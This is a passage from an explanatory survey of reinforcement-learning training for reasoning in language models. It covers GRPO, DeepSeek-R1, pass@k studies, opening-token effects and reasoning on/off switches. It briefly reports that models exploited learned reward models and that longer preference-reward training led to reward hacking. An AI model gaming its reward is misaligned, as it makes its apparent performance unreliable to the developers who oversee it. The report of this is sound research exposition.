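Here std is the standard deviation, which measures how much the rewards vary. Suppose a model makes eight attempts at the Baker Middle School problem and two of them end in the correct answer, 1,251. The mean reward is 0.25 and the std is √(0.25 × 0.75) = 0.433. Each right attempt gets an advantage of 0.75 / 0.433, or about +1.73, and each wrong one gets −0.25 / 0.433, or about −0.58. Training then makes the two right attempts more probable and the six wrong ones less probable.

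| Right attempts out of 8 | Advantage of a right attempt | Advantage of a wrong attempt |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0 |
| 1 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| 2 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 4 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 7 | +0.38 | −2.65 |
| 8 | 0 | – |

A rare success therefore gets a larger advantage than a routine one. If all eight attempts succeed or all eight fail, every reward equals the mean and the standard deviation is zero. The formula would then divide zero by zero, so software usually adds a tiny number to the denominator, which makes every advantage zero. The model then learns nothing from the rewards on that question. More attempts make this less likely on hard questions. If a model has a 5% chance of success on each attempt, eight attempts will all fail about 66% of the time, and sixteen about 44%.

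The full objective also limits how far the model can move at once:

J = (1/G) Σᵢ min(ρᵢAᵢ, clip(ρᵢ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε)Aᵢ) − β D_KL

The ratio ρᵢ is the probability the updated model gives attempt i, divided by the probability the model gave it when generating it. The clip function holds this ratio between 1 − ε and 1 + ε. If ε is 0.2, raising the probability of a correct attempt no longer increases the objective once the attempt is 1.2 times as probable as it was when generated. The last term penalises the model for drifting from a reference version of itself, and β sets the size of the penalty.

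GRPO's main practical advantage over Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), an older and widely used algorithm, is that it doesn't need a value network. PPO needs this second network, which is usually about as large as the model being trained, to predict the eventual reward from an unfinished response. GRPO uses the group's average reward instead.

In its simplest form, GRPO gives every token in a response the same advantage. If a correct response includes a pointless detour, the detour gets as much credit as the step that solved the problem. *DeepSeekMath* also tested rewarding individual steps, which worked better than rewarding only the outcome in an experiment with a 1.3-billion-parameter model. Both versions used learned reward models, so the experiment did not test step rewards against rewards from a program that checks answers.

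### From o1 to DeepSeek-R1-Zero

*Learning to reason with LLMs* (OpenAI, September 2024) announced o1. On the 2024 AIME, o1 averaged 74% with one attempt per problem, compared with 12% for GPT-4o, the company's main model at the time. The preview version released with the announcement scored 44.6%. OpenAI reported that o1's accuracy rose with more reinforcement learning and with more time to think at test time. The charts plot computation on a logarithmic scale, however, so each further gain took several times as much computation. OpenAI did not disclose the training data, the rewards or the algorithm.

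DeepSeek published a training method four months later in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), with a revised version in *Nature* that September. The researchers first trained an experimental model, R1-Zero, without supervised fine-tuning. They suspected that human-written solutions would limit the model, partly because such solutions often leave out the checking and second thoughts that led to them.

DeepSeek started from DeepSeek-V3-Base, a base model with 671 billion parameters, and put every question into the same short template. The template described an assistant that reasons first and then answers, with a pair of markers around each part, but it didn't suggest how to solve the problem. A program gave one reward for a correct answer and another, with equal weight, for using the markers properly. For mathematics, it compared the final answer with the known one, and for programming, it ran the code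 on test cases. DeepSeek avoided learned reward models for these tasks because it had seen models exploit them in long training runs.

At each training step, R1-Zero made 16 attempts at each of 32 questions, for a total of about 5.3 million responses over 10,400 steps. Its pass@1 score on AIME 2024 rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, and a majority vote over 16 attempts reached 86.7%.

Its responses also grew steadily longer, from hundreds of tokens to thousands, although no reward depended on length. It checked its work more and tried different approaches more often. At one point in training, the word "wait" suddenly became much more common. An intermediate version of the model stopped partway through an algebra problem to write "That's an aha moment I can flag here" and started again from the original equation.

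Some of this growth came from a change in the limit on response length. DeepSeek cut off responses at 32,768 tokens until step 8,200, then doubled the limit, and both length and accuracy jumped. R1-Zero's base model, DeepSeek-V3-Base, had also been trained on a lot of mathematics and code, as well as web pages containing answers by OpenAI's models. DeepSeek says it did not include those answers deliberately, but the base model's training data probably contained many examples of written reasoning.

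### Why R1 needed supervised stages

R1-Zero's output was hard to read and sometimes mixed English and Chinese, and the model did poorly on tasks such as writing. DeepSeek therefore trained R1 in four stages. The table gives scores after each stage, with R1-Zero's scores for comparison. IF-Eval tests whether a model follows instructions, and AlpacaEval 2.0 measures how often a judge prefers a model's responses to those of another model.

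| Training stage | AIME 2024 | IF-Eval | AlpacaEval 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Zero | 77.9% | 46.6% | 24.7% |
| 1. Fine-tuning on thousands of readable chains of thought | 59.0% | 71.7% | 50.1% |
| 2. Reinforcement learning on reasoning problems | 74.0% | 72.0% | 55.8% |
| 3. Fine-tuning on selected responses and general data | 78.1% | 78.1% | 62.1% |
| 4. Reinforcement learning on reasoning and general requests | 79.8% | 83.3% | 87.6% |

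The first stage, fine-tuning, made the model better at following instructions but left it well behind R1-Zero in mathematics. Reinforcement learning then closed most of that gap. For the third stage, DeepSeek sampled many responses from the model, kept the good ones, and added examples of ordinary tasks such as writing.

No program can check whether an essay is good, so the fourth stage also used reward models that had learned people's preferences and safety rules. DeepSeek included the preference rewards in only the last 400 of 1,700 steps, because longer training on them led to reward hacking. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), a survey updated since R1's release, argues that these rewards could work only because the earlier stages had made the model's reasoning solid.

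The finished model, R1, scored lower than R1-Zero on some benchmarks. On problems from a Chinese mathematics olympiad, R1 scored 78.8% and R1-Zero 88.1%. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, R1 scored 71.5% and R1-Zero 75.8%. The supervised stages made R1 a far more useful assistant, but R1-Zero's scores show that a strong base model could learn to solve hard problems without them.

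### A second case, and training in 2026

Moonshot AI reached a similar result at almost the same time with *Kimi k1.5* (Du, Gao and colleagues, 2025). It first fine-tuned the model on long chains of thought, then used reinforcement learning with rewards for the final answer. The model scored 77.5% on AIME, and its responses grew longer during training, as R1-Zero's had. Moonshot did not use GRPO, so the growth in length did not depend on that algorithm.

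The Kimi team left out step rewards and a value network because they could discourage mistakes that the model can learn from correcting. Suppose a model writes 834 / 2 = 427, doubles 427 to check it, gets 854, and goes back to correct the mistake. A value network would probably assign a lower value to the step with 427, since an error makes success less likely. But the model has to make some mistakes in training to practise recovering from them. A reward for the final answer gives credit to the whole sequence, including the correction.

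The same basic recipe was still in use in September 2026. *Boosting Deepresearch and LongContext Ability with Self-Generated Deepresearch Rollouts Traces* (2026) describes a model trained in two rounds of reinforcement learning. In the first, the model searches the web and visits pages to answer research questions. For the second, the researchers turn records of those searches into questions that come with 64,000 to 128,000 tokens of source text, and the model must answer them without tools. This round uses GRPO with a reward of 1 or 0, and a response cut off before it finishes gets 0. To preserve the model's ability to search, the researchers penalise it for moving too far from a frozen copy made after the first round. The tasks are much broader than competition mathematics, but the reward still depends only on the result.

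Rewards for final results can also train models that judge solutions. *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trains a model to reason about a solution and then decide whether its outcome is correct, rewarding only the final verdict. The model also gets better at checking individual steps, because careful checking makes a correct verdict more likely. This extends what Uesato and colleagues saw in their reward model trained on final answers, without requiring human step labels.

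### Why longer thinking can emerge

Suppose that in a group of eight attempts, only two are right, and both contain a check that caught a mistake. GRPO gives an advantage of +1.73 to every token in those two attempts, including the words that began the check. In any one group, the link between the check and the right answer could be a coincidence, but over millions of attempts, habits that lead to right answers more often than average become more common. Many of those habits, such as checking and trying again, take more tokens, so responses get longer even though the reward doesn't depend on length.

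Some versions of GRPO may unintentionally add to this. The 2026 model's training objective averages over the tokens in each response, so a wrong response of 10,000 tokens gets a tenth of the penalty per token that a wrong response of 1,000 tokens gets. Among correct responses, however, the same averaging favours shorter ones.

None of this works if the starting model never benefits from thinking. Hanna and Corrado (2025), in *When Can Model-Free Reinforcement Learning be Enough for Thinking?*, turned this condition into a theorem. They separate the part of the situation that affects the reward, s, from the model's thoughts so far, τ. A thought changes τ to τ′ but earns nothing and leaves s as it was. With v for the reward the model can expect from a given point, they proved that if a step of idealised training replaces answering with thinking, then

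v(s, τ′) > v(s, τ)

must already have been true before that training step. In other words, the model must already do better after the thought than without it.

Suppose a model has a 20% chance of being right if it answers at once and a 60% chance if it first writes out an intermediate result. Hanna and Corrado discount later rewards slightly, so with a discount factor of 0.9, writing out the intermediate result has an expected discounted reward of 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.54. Answering at once has an expected reward of only 0.2, so training favours writing out the result first. If doing so left the model's chance at 20%, its expected discounted reward would be only 0.18, and training would favour answering at once.

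To see whether real models meet the condition, Hanna and Corrado asked 11 of them to add five four-digit numbers, with and without partial sums written into the prompt. The partial sums raised every model's accuracy, for example from 5.1% to 96.1% for Qwen2.5-7B and from 0% to 48.8% for Llama-2-7B. But the researchers supplied correct partial sums, so only the last addition remained. The test shows that these models can make good use of the right steps. Reinforcement learning also requires models to write those steps themselves, and the test didn't measure how often they would.

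In a second experiment, which did include learning, Hanna and Corrado trained a small network to move around a grid of 25 squares. In its first training data, the signal A came before trips to one corner and B before trips to the opposite corner. They then rewarded it only for visiting both corners in order, a task it had never seen. The signals had no effect on the grid, but they became part of the network's input. The network learned to output A, go to the first corner, output B and go to the second. When the researchers blocked the signals, it learned much more slowly, and networks without the earlier training did not learn the task at all.

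Hanna and Corrado also proved that a perfect agent would never stop to think, since it would already know the best action. Language models often can't become perfect agents in this sense because transformers are limited in what they can compute without written steps, so thinking can remain useful however long training continues.

A model can learn from its own chains of thought only if some of them reach correct answers. GPT-2 could not learn this way, GPT-J could with hints, and DeepSeek-V3-Base already solved 15.6% of AIME problems before reinforcement learning began. Reinforcement learning can make useful reasoning patterns far more common, but researchers disagree about whether it also adds abilities that the base model lacked.

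## Does training teach a model to reason, or when to reason?

If a base model can already reason, it should be possible to bring out that reasoning without training. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning Without Prompting* (2024) describes a way to do this by changing only the decoding. On a question like the Baker Middle School problem, greedy decoding may give only a number. CoT-decoding generates several responses, each starting with a different one of the most probable first tokens, and some of them contain intermediate steps.

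The method chooses among the responses by measuring the gap between the probabilities of the two most likely tokens where the answer appears. Suppose a model answers at once and gives its first digit a probability of 0.4 and the runner-up 0.3, a gap of 0.1. If it writes "417 x 3" first, the top two digits might have probabilities of 0.95 and 0.02, a gap of 0.93, so the method would pick that response. Responses that showed working tended to have larger gaps. The measure is less precise for open-ended answers, and generating the extra responses takes more computation.

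### Base models catch up with enough attempts

CoT-decoding shows that base models can produce some reasoning, but it doesn't show how much of a trained model's ability they already have. To investigate this, Yue, Chen and colleagues compared pass@k before and after reinforcement learning in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025). For mathematics, they tested Qwen2.5 models with 7 to 32 billion parameters and Llama-3.1-8B.

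The trained models did better with one attempt per problem, but the base models caught up and then overtook them when given tens or hundreds of attempts. On Minerva, a set of quantitative problems, the 32-billion-parameter base model led its trained version by about nine percentage points at 128 attempts per problem.

A small example shows how this can happen. Suppose a base model has a 10% chance of solving each of two problems, and training raises its chance on the first to 90% but lowers its chance on the second to zero:

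| | pass@1 | pass@4 | pass@16 | pass@64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 10% | 34% | 81% | 99.9% |
| After training | 45% | 50% | 50% | 50% |

Yue and colleagues found that training increased both the number of Minerva problems the 7-billion-parameter model solved on almost every attempt and the number it never solved. In another run, pass@1 on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5% while pass@256 fell steadily.

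The losses make sense because GRPO provides no training signal when every attempt at a question fails, so a correct solution that appears once in a hundred attempts is rarely reinforced. Updates from other questions can make it even rarer. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) recommends treating three goals separately: preserving rare correct solutions, making reliable ones more frequent, and discovering new ones. Ordinary reinforcement learning mainly makes reliable solutions more frequent.

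One objection to pass@k is that more attempts also mean more lucky guesses. To check for this, Yue and colleagues read the chains of thought behind correct answers to GSM8K problems that a model solved in fewer than 5% of attempts. The base model had at least one valid chain for 24 of 25 such problems, and the trained model for 23 of 25. On AIME, they checked only about six problems per model and found valid chains for five of the base model's problems and four of the trained model's. The overall pattern was the same on programming tasks, where a guess is very unlikely to pass all the tests.

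They also measured how surprising the trained model's responses were to the base model, using perplexity:

PPL = exp(−(1/T) Σₜ log p(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁))

Here T is the number of tokens, and lower perplexity means less surprising text. The trained model's responses resembled those the base model was most likely to write. But this test used only two AIME problems, and an average can hide a few very unlikely tokens. For example, if 1,000 tokens each have a probability of 0.9, the perplexity is 1.11. Lowering the probability of five tokens to 0.001 raises the perplexity only to 1.15, but makes the whole response hundreds of trillions of times less likely.

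By contrast, a Qwen model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 scored well above its base model at every k tested. Yue and colleagues concluded that a student can learn new reasoning patterns from a teacher, whereas current reinforcement learning mostly makes existing ones more frequent.

### What longer training adds

The ProRL project, led by Mingjie Liu, challenged this conclusion in 2025 by training for longer. According to *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training* (2026), the ProRL paper argues that prolonged training can let a model solve some problems that the base model could not solve even with extensive sampling. *Where RL Breaks* (2026) also cites evidence that the apparent ceiling is partly an artefact of measurement.

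*Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, a follow-up from June 2026, helps reconcile these results. It tracked problems that a base model had failed in all 256 attempts. Some became solvable during ordinary reinforcement learning, including some on a benchmark separate from the training problems. But even more problems that had been solvable became unsolvable, so total pass@256 did not show the gain.

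Chance could account for some of the newly solved problems. A model with a 0.3% chance of success on each attempt fails 256 times in a row about 46% of the time, and might then succeed in a second batch without any training. But the same paper reports that training only on problems with no successes in eight attempts raised pass@256 above the base model's on difficult benchmarks. That result is harder to attribute to chance, because the total number of problems solved increased.

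Another approach is to help the model with problems near or beyond its limit. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) describes a method that finds these problems through repeated sampling, adds guidance from a teacher, and then applies reinforcement learning. The method raised both pass@1 and pass@256 for Qwen, Llama and DeepSeek base models. But the new reasoning patterns came from the teacher, so the result doesn't show that a model can develop them without one.

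Results from shorter training runs more closely fit the account given by Yue and colleagues. In *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026), a small Qwen model using greedy decoding got 29 GSM8K problems wrong before training and right afterwards. The original model solved each of these problems at least once when sampled 64 times. Longer training modestly improved reasoning, but better formatting had a much larger effect.

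*RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026) examined whether training changes how models internally represent arithmetic errors. It attributes the improvement to a change in the final output probabilities, not in those representations. If so, a small adjustment to the output might produce much of the improvement that comes from training.

### Two tokens at the start

Wang and colleagues tested how small that push could be by supplying only the first two tokens of each response. They took the 20 most probable openings and sampled 16 responses from each on 30 problems. They then chose the opening whose final answers agreed most with one another, so they didn't need to know the correct answers.

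For Olmo-3-7B, the search selected a full stop, a blank line and "Okay". This opening raised the model's pass@1 on MATH-500 from 42% to 78%, slightly above the 75% of a version trained with reinforcement learning. For Qwen3-14B, the search selected "Alright" and a comma, which raised the score from 72% to 87%, the same as after reinforcement learning.

These openings made responses longer, but length alone doesn't explain the gain. Some other openings produced responses twice as long and scored below the model's usual 42%. "Okay" also kept its advantage when the researchers cut off all responses at the same length, for cutoffs of 1,000 tokens or more.

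Reinforcement learning made the same openings more common. Over 300 training steps, the probability of Olmo-3-7B's opening rose from 0.14 to 0.65, and that of Qwen3-14B's from 0.04 to 0.58. The trained and untrained models differed most in their first two tokens. After that, their next-token predictions mostly matched when they were given the same preceding text.

The clearest test swapped the models partway through a response. One model wrote everything up to the first blank line and the next two tokens, and the other continued:

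| Opening written by | Rest written by | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | Base model | 41.7% |
| Base model | Trained model | 43.7% |
| Trained model | Trained model | 75.1% |
| Trained model | Base model | 77.7% |

In this experiment, nearly all of the gain came from the opening. The trained model did little better than the base model when it had to continue from a bad opening. Wang and colleagues also reached similar accuracy without any reinforcement learning, by editing a single weight matrix in the base model to make the opening more likely.

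Training can tie this habit to a particular prompt. A 32-billion-parameter Olmo model scored 89.7% on MATH-500 with the prompt used in its reinforcement learning, but 54.3% with a different one. Supplying the opening of the response raised the second score to 92.4%. The model could still solve the problems with the second prompt, but it often failed to start in a way that used that ability.

### Chicken and "duck duck goose"

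"Okay" doesn't describe a method of reasoning, so its effect probably comes from what followed it in the training data. Olmo-3-7B's developers included many written solutions in mid-training, a late stage of base-model training on selected text. About 83% of the synthetic reasoning examples in this data began with "Okay".

Wang and colleagues tested the connection by editing the data and repeating a shortened version of mid-training, with 10 billion tokens instead of 100 billion. In one version, they replaced "okay" with "chicken" throughout. In another, they also changed many "Question:" labels to "Okay," so that the word would introduce questions instead of solutions. The table shows MATH-500 scores with each opening word after a blank line:

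| Opening | Original data | "Okay" replaced by "chicken" | "Okay" also used before questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| None supplied | 13.8% | 23.3% | 26.7% |
| Okay | 31.9% | 38.3% | 0.2% |
| Chicken | 2.4% | 37.2% | 40.1% |

With the original data, "Chicken" could lead the model to invent a problem about chicken nuggets. After the replacement, the same word led it to write "Chicken, so I need to factor the expression" and solve the given problem. The model still used "chicken" for the bird or the food in ordinary sentences.

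"Okay" still worked after the first edit, probably because the model had already learned its effect before mid-training. It stopped working only when the new data paired it with questions, after which the model responded to a mathematics problem by writing another question.

A similar edit worked for an instruction in the prompt. The researchers replaced "step by step" with "duck duck goose" in the training data, and accuracy with "Think duck duck goose" rose from 6% to 17%. The same edited model scored 15% with "Think step by step". Both scores are low, partly because the mid-training was short, but they are direct evidence that the wording effects Kojima and colleagues found could come from associations in the training data.

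These experiments also show why calling a base model "untrained" can mislead. Olmo's mid-training data included reasoning written by other models, such as QwQ and Gemini, so some of the reasoning that the opening elicited may have come from a form of distillation. Reinforcement learning had less to add because mid-training had already supplied examples of reasoning.

Models without much of this material may respond differently. Llama-3.1-8B, which Meta released before the first public reasoning models, scored no more than 2% with any opening Wang and colleagues tried. When the prompt contained worked examples, it scored 18.7%, and each opening they tested lowered that score. The best opening added only two or three points for Qwen2.5-Math-7B, because that model already wrote solutions by default.

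### Steering a base model at the right moments

A good opening can start a chain of thought, but a long solution also requires decisions along the way, such as when to check a result or try another method. Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2026), in *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, tested whether base models can already carry out these behaviours if something tells them when. They built a hybrid of a base model and its reasoning version:

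1. They recorded the reasoning model's internal activity as it wrote, averaged it over each sentence, and used a small network called a sparse autoencoder to sort the sentences into 5 to 15 kinds, such as checking a result.
2. For each kind, they trained a vector, a list of numbers that pushes the base model towards that behaviour when added to its internal activity.
3. They let the base model write a response. Wherever the two models preferred different next tokens, the reasoning model's activity determined which vector to add.

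They then calculated how much of the difference in accuracy the hybrid recovered:

R = (hybrid − base) / (reasoning model − base)

For example, Qwen2.5-32B scored 69.5% on GSM8K, its hybrid 95.5%, and the reasoning model trained from it with reinforcement learning 97.2%. The hybrid therefore recovered about 94% of the gap. These are results for some of the nine pairs of models:

| Base model | Training of the reasoning model | Recovered on GSM8K | Recovered on MATH-500 |
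|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | Reinforcement learning | 71% | 83% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Reinforcement learning | 88% | 50% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | Reinforcement learning | 94% | 60% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Distillation from R1 | −3% | 1% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | Distillation from R1 | 32% | 15% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | Fine-tuning, then reinforcement learning | 29% | 14% |

Across three sets of mathematics problems, the hybrids recovered about 76% of the gap for models trained with reinforcement learning and 11% for distilled ones. The 11% appears to include the model with mixed training in the table's last row. The four purely distilled models average about 8%.

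The vectors acted on only about 5% to 12% of tokens for the models trained with reinforcement learning. Recovery depended on choosing the right behaviour, and fell from about 77% to between 20% and 28% when Venhoff and colleagues picked a random kind of vector at each point. Replacing the vectors with random directions made the base model worse.

They conclude that reinforcement learning mainly teaches a model when to use behaviours it already has, while distillation can add new ones. The contrast is persuasive at 32 billion parameters, where the compared models started from the same base and reached similar scores. The title overstates the result, though, because 40% to 50% of the gap on MATH-500 remained unexplained with the two largest hybrids.

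The base model also had considerable help. The researchers trained the vectors to predict the reasoning model's tokens, so the vectors may encode more than timing. Venhoff and colleagues acknowledge that low recovery for distilled models could reflect a weakness in how they trained the vectors. Part of the recovered gap may also be unrelated to reasoning. The 32-billion-parameter base model scored slightly lower on GSM8K than the 7-billion-parameter one, which suggests that it often failed to present an answer it could have found.

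### Borrowing 4% of the tokens

Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, intervened more directly and on harder problems. They trained Qwen3-4B with reinforcement learning, then ran the trained model alongside the base model on all 120 problems from AIME 2022 to 2025. The base model wrote the response, but wherever the two models had different top choices for the next token, the program used the trained model's choice. This affected about 4% of tokens.

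| Method | AIME pass@1 | Share of the training gain |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 10.0% | 0% |
| Base model, starting with "Alright" | 13.2% | 35% |
| The same, using its own top choice wherever the models disagreed | 14.7% | 51% |
| Base model, using the trained model's top choice wherever they disagreed | 18.4% | 90.5% |
| Trained model | 19.3% | 100% |

Every response in the fourth row also began with "Alright", because that was the first point where the base and trained models disagreed. The opening therefore accounted for a third of the gain, and the trained model's later choices added more than half. Using the base model's own top choices at those later points helped much less, so making a firm choice there was not enough to produce the gain.

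Although few tokens were borrowed, the average response grew from 3,248 tokens to 6,217, close to the trained model's 6,504, because the base model had to continue from each changed word. In one problem about overlapping cases, a borrowed "Wait" came after a calculated total, and the response then checked for double counting.

When Zhang and colleagues inserted "Wait" by rule after certain formulas, accuracy fell to 4.5%. They also examined successful responses to problems the base model had failed to solve in 16 attempts. About three-quarters of the replacements in those responses were ordinary changes of wording, and about 2% were words such as "Wait" and "Alright", so copying the visible signs of reflection misses most of what the trained model contributes.

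### Power sampling

Reinforcement learning might simply make the base model's most probable responses more common. Power sampling, which Karan and Du introduced in 2025, tries to get the same effect without training by choosing whole responses with probability

q(y | x) ∝ p(y | x)^α

where the symbol ∝ means "proportional to", and α is greater than 1. This differs from lowering the temperature, which sharpens one token at a time. Suppose one opening has a probability of 0.6 but leads to six equally likely responses, while another has 0.4 and leads to a single response. With a temperature of 1/4, the first opening wins about 84% of the time. With power sampling at α = 4, the single response wins about 98% of the time, because its probability is 0.4 and each of the others has only 0.1.

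The method approximates this distribution by repeatedly rewriting parts of a response. Karan and Du reported that it scored close to GRPO on MATH-500. In tests by Zhang and colleagues, it raised Qwen3-4B's score on the same benchmark from 71.1% to 73.5%, far below the 84.4% reached with reinforcement learning.

On AIME, power sampling brought no gain over greedy decoding. It scored 13.8% on the 2025 problems, compared with 13.3% for greedy decoding, and 10.0% on the 2022 to 2024 problems, compared with 11.1%. It also nearly doubled the share of responses with no final answer, to 22.4%. A limit above 8,192 tokens might have helped. In this setting, though, the trained model's useful choices were not just those already most likely under its base model.

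### Why the opening explains more in one study than another

The opening recovered the whole gain for Olmo-3-7B on MATH-500 but only a third for Qwen3-4B on AIME. The first four rows below come from Wang and colleagues and the last from Zhang and colleagues:

| Model | Problems | Base | With opening | After training | Share of gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo-3-7B | MATH-500 | 42.2% | 77.9% | 75.0% | 109% |
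| Olmo-3-7B | AIME 2024 | 12.0% | 23.3% | 35.2% | 49% |
| Qwen3-14B | MATH-500 | 72.2% | 86.6% | 86.8% | 99% |
| Qwen3-14B | AIME 2024 | 10.1% | 30.0% | 26.6% | 121% |
| Qwen3-4B | AIME 2022–2025 | 10.0% | 13.2% | 19.3% | 35% |

Problem difficulty is part of the explanation. On many MATH-500 problems, a model may only need to start working carefully, while on an AIME problem it has more chances to go wrong later. This fits the two Olmo results, where the opening's share fell by more than half on the harder problems.

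But Qwen3-14B got the full gain from its opening even on AIME, so the choice of model matters too. It is larger than Qwen3-4B, and its training may have made its reasoning after the opening more reliable. The opening also has to suit the model. Wang and colleagues searched for an opening for each model and prompt, and found "To determine" for Qwen3-4B. Zhang and colleagues used "Alright" because their trained model favoured it, and searching for an opening might have recovered more.

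The amount of reinforcement learning also affects the comparison. Wang and colleagues trained Qwen3-14B for 300 steps on 7,500 mathematics problems, with responses of up to 4,096 tokens. Zhang and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B for 460 steps on a different collection of problems. A weaker training run produces a smaller gain, so the same opening recovers a larger share of it.

Finally, Wang and colleagues allowed up to 31,744 tokens per response at test time, nearly four times the limit used by Zhang and colleagues. A base model that starts well but works inefficiently can still finish within the higher limit, while a lower limit favors a trained model that reaches an answer sooner. Neither study varied these factors one at a time, so their separate effects remain unknown.

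### What would count as a new ability

A useful test of whether training taught a model to reason has to set a realistic number of attempts for the base model, rather than require that it could never have produced the solution. A language model normally gives every possible text some probability, however tiny, so with enough attempts it would eventually write any proof.

*What Outcome RL Buys* (2026) proposes one such test. It counts a solved problem as new knowledge only if the base model finished all eight attempts and got every one wrong. The requirement to finish matters because a trained model can also gain by answering before it runs out of tokens. Few of the trained model's gains passed this test.

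Eight attempts can mistake a rare ability for a missing one, since a model with a 10% chance of success on each attempt fails all eight about 43% of the time. Because this error makes the test easier to pass, it is more notable that so few gains passed. Even 256 failures show only that the chance of success is probably below about 1.2%.

A stronger case for new ability would therefore require the base model to fail hundreds of attempts, even with enough tokens to finish and the best opening anyone could find. The trained model would also have to solve the same problems regularly, with valid reasoning, and do as well on similar problems outside its training. If a teacher supplied any of the solutions, the result would be weak evidence of what reinforcement learning can discover.

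No experiment described here meets all these conditions. The hybrid of Zhang and colleagues comes close in one respect, solving 67.5% of the AIME problems at least once in 256 attempts, compared with about 61% for both the base and trained models. But its lead over the base model could be due to chance, and Zhang and colleagues say their results do not establish that training created solutions unavailable to the base model.

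For short problems, the evidence suggests that reinforcement learning mostly teaches a model when to use what it already knows. On long tasks, the distinction becomes harder to draw. If a task requires 100 correct decisions in a row and a model makes each one correctly 90% of the time, the model succeeds about once in 38,000 attempts. At 99%, it succeeds more than a third of the time. Training that only made familiar decisions more reliable would therefore let the model complete a task that its base model would almost certainly not complete in 256 attempts.

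## How is reasoning switched on, off and sized in current models?

Training may mostly teach a model when to reason, but developers can also let the user decide. Most reasoning models now have a setting for this. Some settings add a few words to the prompt, while others fix the first tokens of the response or stop the model after a certain number of tokens.

### Plain instructions

The simplest control is a sentence in the system prompt, such as "Think step by step before you answer" or "Give only the final answer". Orca's system prompts worked this way. The model receives the sentence as ordinary text and follows it only as far as it was trained to.

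Asking a model not to reason doesn't reliably stop it. In *Spontaneous reasoning reorders language models' gains from chain-of-thought*, Ariel, Hadad and colleagues (2026) asked 29 open models for a final answer without any working. On both GSM8K and MATH-500, 43% of responses ran past 16 tokens. A language model acting as judge found a reasoning step in about two-thirds of those, so between a quarter and a third of all responses contained written reasoning.

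Stricter wording helped only partly. On GSM8K, nearly every response was long when the prompt had no instruction about showing working, and a third were still long when the prompt forbade it "under any circumstances". Five example problems with answers but no working were more effective, cutting the share of long responses from 43.7% to 4.0%. This fits the earlier finding that examples mainly show a model what kind of text to write.

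### Switches learned in training

A model follows an instruction much more reliably when developers train it to do so. NVIDIA did this in 2025 with its Llama-Nemotron models, whose system prompt contains either "detailed thinking on" or "detailed thinking off". The training data included questions with two responses, one with a long chain of thought and one without, each paired with the matching phrase.

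The phrase lets fine-tuning train the same parameters to produce both kinds of response. If the Baker Middle School problem appeared equally often with each kind and nothing in the input told them apart, the model could do no better than give each opening a probability of 0.5, which adds log 2, or about 0.69, to the loss every time. With the phrase in the input, the model can bring this loss close to zero by making the long response's opening likely after "on" and the short response's opening likely after "off". The largest Llama-Nemotron model scored 72.5% on AIME 2025 with thinking on and 16.7% with it off.

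Other developers put the switch in the chat template, the fixed text that software wraps around the user's message:

| Model | What the model receives with thinking on | What it receives with thinking off |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-Nemotron | "detailed thinking on" in the system prompt | "detailed thinking off" in the system prompt |
| Qwen3, template setting | A response with no closed thinking section, which the model goes on to fill | A response that starts with an empty, closed thinking section |
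| Qwen3, tag in the message | A think tag | A no-think tag, after which the model writes the empty section itself |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | A marker that opens a thinking section | A marker that closes one |
| gpt-oss | "Reasoning: low", "medium" or "high" in the system message | No such state |

According to the *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025), Alibaba's team first trained the model to reason, then fine-tuned it on a mixture of responses with full and empty thinking sections. Some reasoning examples had no tag to switch thinking on or off, which made thinking the default. Other examples were conversations with several conflicting tags, where the response followed the last one. After this stage, the model scored 88.7% on a test of following these tags, and further reinforcement learning raised the score to 98.9%.

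The gpt-oss models, which OpenAI released with open weights in August 2025, let users choose a reasoning level but not turn reasoning off. Tinfoil, a company that hosts open models, notes that gpt-oss's response format defines only low, medium and high, and that a request for "none" returns an error.

Users can't always tell whether a switch has worked. In *Disable thinking for Gemma 4*, a post on a Google forum, letanloc complained of waiting more than 60 seconds for the answer to a simple question. One user replied that a special marker at the start of the system prompt turns thinking on and removing it turns thinking off, but another user with the same problem doubted this. Another suggestion was to set "include_thoughts" to false. In Google's Gemini interface, that setting controls whether the user sees a summary of the thinking, so it may hide the reasoning without saving any time.

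### Reasoning with the mode off

An empty thinking section makes a short answer likely, but the model can still reason in the answer itself. Ariel and colleagues tested Qwen4-Max, Alibaba's commercial flagship, with its reasoning mode off and asked only for final answers. It gave long responses to 76% of the questions in each of two benchmarks, GSM8K and MATH-500. The judge checked 80 of these long responses and found a reasoning step in every one.

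The training data affect how much a model still reasons with thinking off. *Demystifying Hybrid Thinking* (2025) reports that models separate the two modes better when developers use more data, teach reasoning first, and take the examples for each mode from different questions. The last finding conflicts with NVIDIA's practice of pairing two responses with one question. With the improved recipe, the word "wait" appeared 522 times instead of 5,917 in responses to MATH-500 problems with thinking off, and the average response shrank from 1,085 tokens to 585, which still leaves plenty of room for working.

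Google Cloud's *Thinking* warns that Gemini 2.5 Flash may output "reasoning-style text" even with a thinking budget of zero. Google introduced a "minimal" thinking level for some later models, but the *Gemini 3 developer guide* cautions that it doesn't guarantee that thinking is off.

To get a direct answer more reliably, Ariel and colleagues wrote the opening of the answer themselves and let the model generate at most 16 more tokens, which leaves almost no room for reasoning. This method requires an interface that lets the user start the model's response, and doing so can change how some models answer.

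### Budgets and effort levels

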